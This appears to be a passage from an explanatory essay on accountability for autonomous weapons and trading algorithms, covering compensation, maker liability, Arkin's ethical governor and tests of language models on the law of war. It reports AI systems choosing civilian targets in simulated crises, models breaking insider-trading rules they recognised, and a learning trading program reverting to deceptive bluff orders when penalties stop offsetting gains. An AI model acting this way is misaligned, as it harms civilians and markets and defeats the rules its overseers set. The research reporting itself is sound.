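The proposal faces three serious objections. An army might place its weapons among civilians so that the enemy has to pay compensation for harming them. A rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost and stop trying to avoid the deaths. Accidents with satellites are rare, while civilian deaths in war are common, so governments would be agreeing to pay far more. An institution could reduce the first problem by making an army that had used civilians as shields share the cost. The second is a reason to keep criminal trials alongside compensation.

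The hardest problem is getting anyone to pay. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a UN commission awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants, and finished paying them in 2022. The money came from Iraq's oil exports, which the Security Council could draw on because Iraq had lost the war. Relatives of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia can apply to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which European governments helped to set up in 2023. They would not have to prove whether a person or a machine chose the propane tanks as a target. But the register only records claims, and Russia may never pay them.

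Liability without fault would be easier to enforce in markets, because trading firms have assets and can buy insurance. But the losses are harder to define. If a firm's mistaken sale pushes a share from $100 to $96, an investor who sells at that price loses $4 and the buyer gains $4. A firm that had to repay every loser, and could recover nothing from the winners, might owe far more than the net harm. The rule would work better for cases such as clearly mistaken orders whose victims an exchange can identify.

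### Where makers stand

Lawmakers have mostly placed these duties on the deployer of the software rather than the company that made it. The EU's technical standard makes a trading firm fully responsible even for software it has bought. US rules also cover some of the people who design the software. Since 2017, brokers' employees who are mainly responsible for designing share-trading algorithms have had to pass a securities exam and register. The rule does not cover an outside company that sells a program.

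The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the makers of AI systems but does little about trading or war. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. Companies that make general-purpose language models have some duties under the Act, whoever their customers are. But the AFM has identified a gap when the public uses these models for investment tips, because the EU's rules on investment advice were written for firms and identifiable people.

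New EU rules on defective products will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A maker can be liable for a defect that kills or injures someone or damages property, even if it was not negligent. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, so they will not help an investor who loses savings to a faulty trading program.

Makers of American weapons have strong protection. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

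- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The last condition gives makers a reason to disclose faults. The first condition is hard to apply to software that learns. A government can specify that a munition must recognise 95 per cent of tanks, but it cannot approve in advance what the program will learn to treat as a tank. A court might find this specification too vague to protect the maker. But if the death occurred in combat, the *Koohi* decision would probably protect the maker anyway.

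A maker can also try to limit how customers use its products. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use of its models. It insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that decisions about lawful military use belonged to the government, not a supplier. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

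Both sides had a reasonable argument. A maker may know better than anyone how often its model fails, and a company that sells a product for a use it considers unsafe bears some responsibility for the result. But voters can't remove a company that decides what an army may do, as they can a government. A supplier's refusal also has limited effect when the army can buy elsewhere, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. Even where a maker's conditions remain in force, they are terms in a contract between the maker and the army, so someone whose relatives died because the army broke them would have no right to enforce them.

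## Whether machines should be given ethical rules of their own

A maker's contract can restrict how an army uses a machine, but not what the machine does after launch. Some philosophers and engineers want to give the machine ethical rules so that it weighs the harm before it acts. Moor was thinking of armed drones near civilians when he wrote that fixed safety limits, which characterize an implicit ethical agent, are "too little".

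### Why fixed limits may not be enough

Moor makes much the same argument as Wallach and Allen in *Moral Machines*:

1. Machines already make choices that harm people or spare them.
2. Designers cannot foresee every situation in which a machine will have to choose.
3. In situations that nobody foresaw, fixed limits may produce the wrong result.
4. A machine that could identify and weigh the ethically relevant facts would do better there.
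5. Such machines should therefore have that ability.

Few people would deny that machines already make such choices. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach named power grids, financial networks and lethal weapons as the areas where computers were most likely to harm a number of people. Foresight is also limited, as in the case of the air-defence gun whose no-fire sector was set to protect a hospital that later moved. Wallach also writes in Philosophy Now that machines must process moral considerations themselves once designers can no longer predict how the machines will respond to new inputs. Self-learning trading algorithms have arguably reached that point.

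It is less clear that a machine could weigh ethical facts well. Moor argues that it would not need consciousness to do so, since a chess program plays well without it by receiving the right information and processing it well. He considers the lack of common sense a more serious problem, because computers struggle in open and unpredictable surroundings. He would start with limited tasks, such as distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, when officials handled relief badly.

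Giving machines broad ethical rules is not enough. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, for example, may not injure people or let them come to harm. Moor observes that a robot with this rule might have to roam the world looking for people to protect.

An explicit ethical agent can be quite simple. Winfield describes a robot that simulates the consequences of each action it could take, then selects one using hard-coded rules for minimising harm. He counts it as an explicit ethical agent but calls it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot choose otherwise or justify what it did.

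Moor also accepts that competence alone is not enough to justify letting a machine decide. A robot might be very good at choosing someone's dinner, but that person could still reasonably want to choose it themselves. The argument therefore depends on the further premise that people may properly hand the decision to a machine, and much of the dispute about weapons is over that premise.

### The case for safe machines instead

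The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue that a machine that can hurt people has to be safe, but that doesn't mean it has to reason about ethics. A lift door, for example, should stop when it touches a passenger, and it can do so without moral reasoning. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examined the usual reasons for building moral machines, including preventing harm, winning public trust and the hope that machines will reason better than people. They found none of them convincing, and argued that companies should stop developing such machines for sale until someone offered better reasons.

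The accidents in markets and war mostly support those who doubt that machines need ethical rules of their own. A working account limit could have stopped Knight Capital's router, and a cap on the value of a basket would have stopped Citigroup's sale. A narrower target profile might have saved the Tornado. These are ordinary safety measures, and none of them requires a machine to make ethical judgments.

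Formosa and Ryan agree that machines should be safe but think there are good reasons to program ethics into them as well. They answer the worry that people disagree too much about ethics for anyone to program it by saying that there is broad agreement on some matters, including the laws of war. They also point out that programs learned to play the board game Go expertly even though nobody could write down exactly how an expert plays. But Go has an undisputed score that a program can learn from over millions of games, and nobody has a comparable score for whether an attack did too much harm to civilians.

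Safety limits work only for dangers that someone has foreseen. Designers can also keep machines out of situations that call for moral judgement. This is sensible, but speed and cost give armies and trading firms reasons not to do it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, turned the idea into a design for armed robots. With US Army funding, he and his colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the robot's weapons. It works in six steps:

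1. **Proposed action.** The control software proposes to fire at a target.
2. **Evidence.** The governor turns data from sensors, maps and intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The robot must also have identified the target with more certainty than a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares these statements with rules from the laws of war and the mission's own orders. A single breach leads to a veto.
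4. **Obligations.** At least one of the mission's orders must require the attack. If none does, the governor vetoes it.
5. **Civilian harm.** Starting with the most effective weapon, the governor searches for the release position that would do the least damage without breaking a prohibition. If the damage would still be too great for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon.
6. **Release or veto.** If some combination passes, the robot may fire. Otherwise the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

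People rate a target's importance from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a rating of 1 allowed no civilian harm, 2 allowed a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. Arkin's team described these values as hypothetical.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a simulation of a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The robot's control software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because cemeteries were on its list of protected cultural sites. In another simulation, an enemy convoy with an importance of 2 had stopped between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

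The governor depends on judgements that people have already made. Someone rated the convoy's importance, decided how much civilian harm that rating allowed and marked the hospital on the map. It also depends on the robot being able to tell fighters from civilians. If the sensors label a wedding guest as a fighter, the governor will not apply the rules that protect civilians. The rules can also be too strict. A cemetery may lose its legal protection if fighters shoot from it, but the prototype's rule made no exception for that.

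*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more modest design. Its software blocks any attack outside the mission plan and records who authorised each attack, but a commander and a legal officer judge whether the target is lawful and the harm proportionate. This limits the software to checks it can do reliably, but again raises the problem of giving the officers enough time to decide.

### Frightened soldiers and fearless machines

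Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, only better than soldiers. One of his main reasons is that a robot need not protect itself. Suppose someone approaches who may be an attacker. Let *p* be the probability that they are, and *L* the number of lives a real attacker would take. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pL* lives. Firing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, the chance of killing a civilian. Leaving aside any military advantage, firing costs fewer innocent lives only if

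*p* > 1 / (1 + *L*)

If an attacker would certainly kill a soldier, *L* is 1, so the soldier should be more than 50 per cent sure before firing. If the attacker could destroy only a robot, and an army valued the robot at a hundredth of a life, the threshold would be 99 per cent. But the robot loses this advantage when it is guarding soldiers, because their lives are then at stake.

Arkin adds that robots would feel no anger and could combine information from more sensors. They also need not distort the facts to fit their expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A robot might even report crimes by the soldiers it worked with.

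His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops serving in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Troops with high anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low anger.

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
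| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

*Warfare* (2026) cites the middle row as the share who would not report a comrade, but some of those who did not agree may have been unsure.

The survey is a good reason to worry about soldiers, but it is not evidence about robots. A computer without fear or anger can still make mistakes, as the Patriot's did when it classified the Tornado as a missile. Arkin listed telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remained, and said it was too early to know whether the work would succeed. He also told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback from the Defense Department after handing in the project. His team tested the governor in simulation,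 and no public evidence shows how it would perform in a war.

Heller would compare machines with soldiers separately for each kind of fighting. He thinks machines may well outperform soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but could take decades to do so in close fighting in dense cities, if they ever do. He also thinks machines are easier to train, because they can rehearse more situations and because no exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death. But rehearsal helps only if it resembles the real war, and Heller's critics doubt that the training data will be good enough.

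### Whether fewer deaths would settle the matter

Some critics object to more than the number of deaths. Sparrow's complaint about killing people "like vermin" concerns respect, which a low error rate does not guarantee. In a 2024 reply that Heller quotes, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic write that machines "lack a conception of the value of life". They also doubt that programming a weapon in advance is the same as deciding to kill a person in the moment.

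Heller asks whether the difference matters to a dead civilian. He thinks that if machines killed fewer civilians by mistake, it would be ethically problematic to reject them and accept the extra deaths. He calls Sparrow a "soft" opponent who would presumably change his mind if machines proved better at obeying the law.

Schwarz and Renic may also be thinking of mercy. A soldier can decide to spare someone whom the law allows him to kill, but Arkin's robot has orders to attack any target that passes the checks unless an operator steps in. Heller replies that compassion comes with biases and negative emotions. For example, a soldier might spare an enemy who reminds him of his brother and shoot the next one.

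If machines halved the number of civilians killed, respect for the victims would be a weak reason to reject the machines, since the people saved would deserve respect too. But Heller's argument applies only to weapons that have passed his test, which is that they obey the law at least as well as soldiers do.

### How well language models apply the law of war

Language models might supply some of the judgement about context that Arkin's governor lacked. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a test in which eight models received 322 requests for help in breaking the law of war, for example by attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests. But these requests were explicitly designed to elicit violations. If a commander asks how to capture a town, the model itself has to identify that a hospital is in the way.

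*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task by giving nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asking each model for a plan. Three language models then graded the plans using checklists by military lawyers.

| Model | Legal limits it identified | Occasions on which it complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% |
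| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% |

The small Llama model ran on a laptop, which matters for soldiers or drones without a link to a data centre. When the researchers compressed it further, as engineers often do to save memory, its compliance fell to 7.5 per cent.

Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that models broke the law mainly because they failed to notice a limit. Their evidence is mainly a correlation across models, and a weak model might be bad at both noticing limits and obeying the law for the same reason. Still, asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which suggests that prompting them to look for limits helps a little. In the insider-trading experiments, by contrast, some models recognised a rule and broke it anyway.

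Even the best model broke the law in 8% of cases where a limit applied. The comparison included only models, so it does not show whether officers would have done better. All three judges were also among the models tested, though they agreed with human experts about 90% of the time on a smaller sample. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

A model's choices can also get worse as a conflict goes on, which a test with only one question per model would miss. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models, all of which chose some civilian targets. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5. Across the models, the average estimate of civilian casualties from the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

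A model that works as an agent may also have to decide when to consult a person. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that the model still has to interpret any explicit rule engineers write for this. A model that has not detected a hospital, for example, is unlikely to consult anyone about it.

### Rules inside a trading program

In *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* (2017), computer scientist Michael Wellman and finance professor Uday Rajan argued that more capable trading agents would take the initiative in more of their work. They therefore called for clearer ethical and legal boundaries, along with norms for such agents and ways to enforce them. Suppose a program's only instruction is to profit from price differences between two exchanges. A simple version waits for a difference to appear, but a more capable one might learn to create a difference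 by placing misleading orders, which its instructions don't forbid.

One way to give a self-learning algorithm a rule is to subtract a penalty from its reward. The program described earlier earns $5 from a plain sale and $25 from a bluff. If the firm subtracts $50 whenever its checks catch a bluff, and they catch half of them, the average penalty is $25. A bluff then earns nothing on average, and the program learns to avoid it. If the market changes and a bluff brings in $40, it earns $15 on average after the penalty. A program that is still learning may then go back to bluffing, even though the rule is still in place.

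The AFM warned in April 2026 that harmful behaviour may survive such constraints, and that later training can weaken the constraints themselves. It added that training a language model on a narrow task can cause "emergent misalignment", in which the model also starts to behave badly in other areas. The effect appears stronger in more capable models.

Arkin's team reduced this danger by putting the governor outside the robot's control software and allowing no changes from learning during a mission. Trading firms do something similar when they use separate controls to cap the price and size of orders. Retraining the trading program does not weaken those caps, but they are much cruder than an ethical judgement. They can block an order that is too large but may miss a bluff, which can look like any other order until the program cancels it.

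A firm can use fixed caps to limit the damage a program does, and it can train the program to make misconduct less likely. It also has to keep checking what the program does, because neither method guarantees that the program will follow the rules.

### Whether anyone would be less responsible

One view is that users deserve less blame if a machine with ethical rules still kills the wrong people. A commander who chose a weapon that checks each target against the law has taken more care than one who chose a weapon that doesn't. If the machine could really weigh reasons, it would also be more like a subordinate than an artillery shell, and Sparrow thinks this reduces the commander's blame. But nobody can punish the machine, so the blame that the commander avoids doesn't pass to anyone else.

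Arkin and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that "the responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed, and commanded" the robot, because it acts on rules and beliefs that people gave it and can inspect. They also designed a "responsibility advisor" to make this clear before a mission. The operator logs in, chooses a mission and accepts, one by one, the orders that oblige the robot to fire. The operator then reviews any prohibitions that have changed since their training and types their name to accept responsibility.

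Under the design, overriding a veto requires codes from two people, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can immediately stop the robot from firing, without giving a reason. *Warfare* similarly suggests that it may make more sense to blame the person who decided to use the weapon than the weapon itself.

But typing a name does not give the operator more control. An operator who has read every rule still cannot tell whether the sensors will mistake a farmer for a fighter, and the signature could make it easier to blame the person nearest the machine. The design also depends on rules that people can read. Arkin and colleagues did not recommend neural networks or similar methods for the ethical parts of their system, and nobody can inspect a language model's rules one by one.

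Arkin and colleagues' view is more convincing, because ethical rules create more decisions that people can be asked to answer for. If the simulated attack on the convoy had been real, the families of the people in the taxi could have asked who rated the convoy's importance at 2 and who decided that this rating allowed some civilian harm. They could also have asked who translated the law into the governor's rules and who typed their own name before the mission. If the weapon had instead learned from examples how much harm to accept, it would be much harder to find anyone who could explain that choice.
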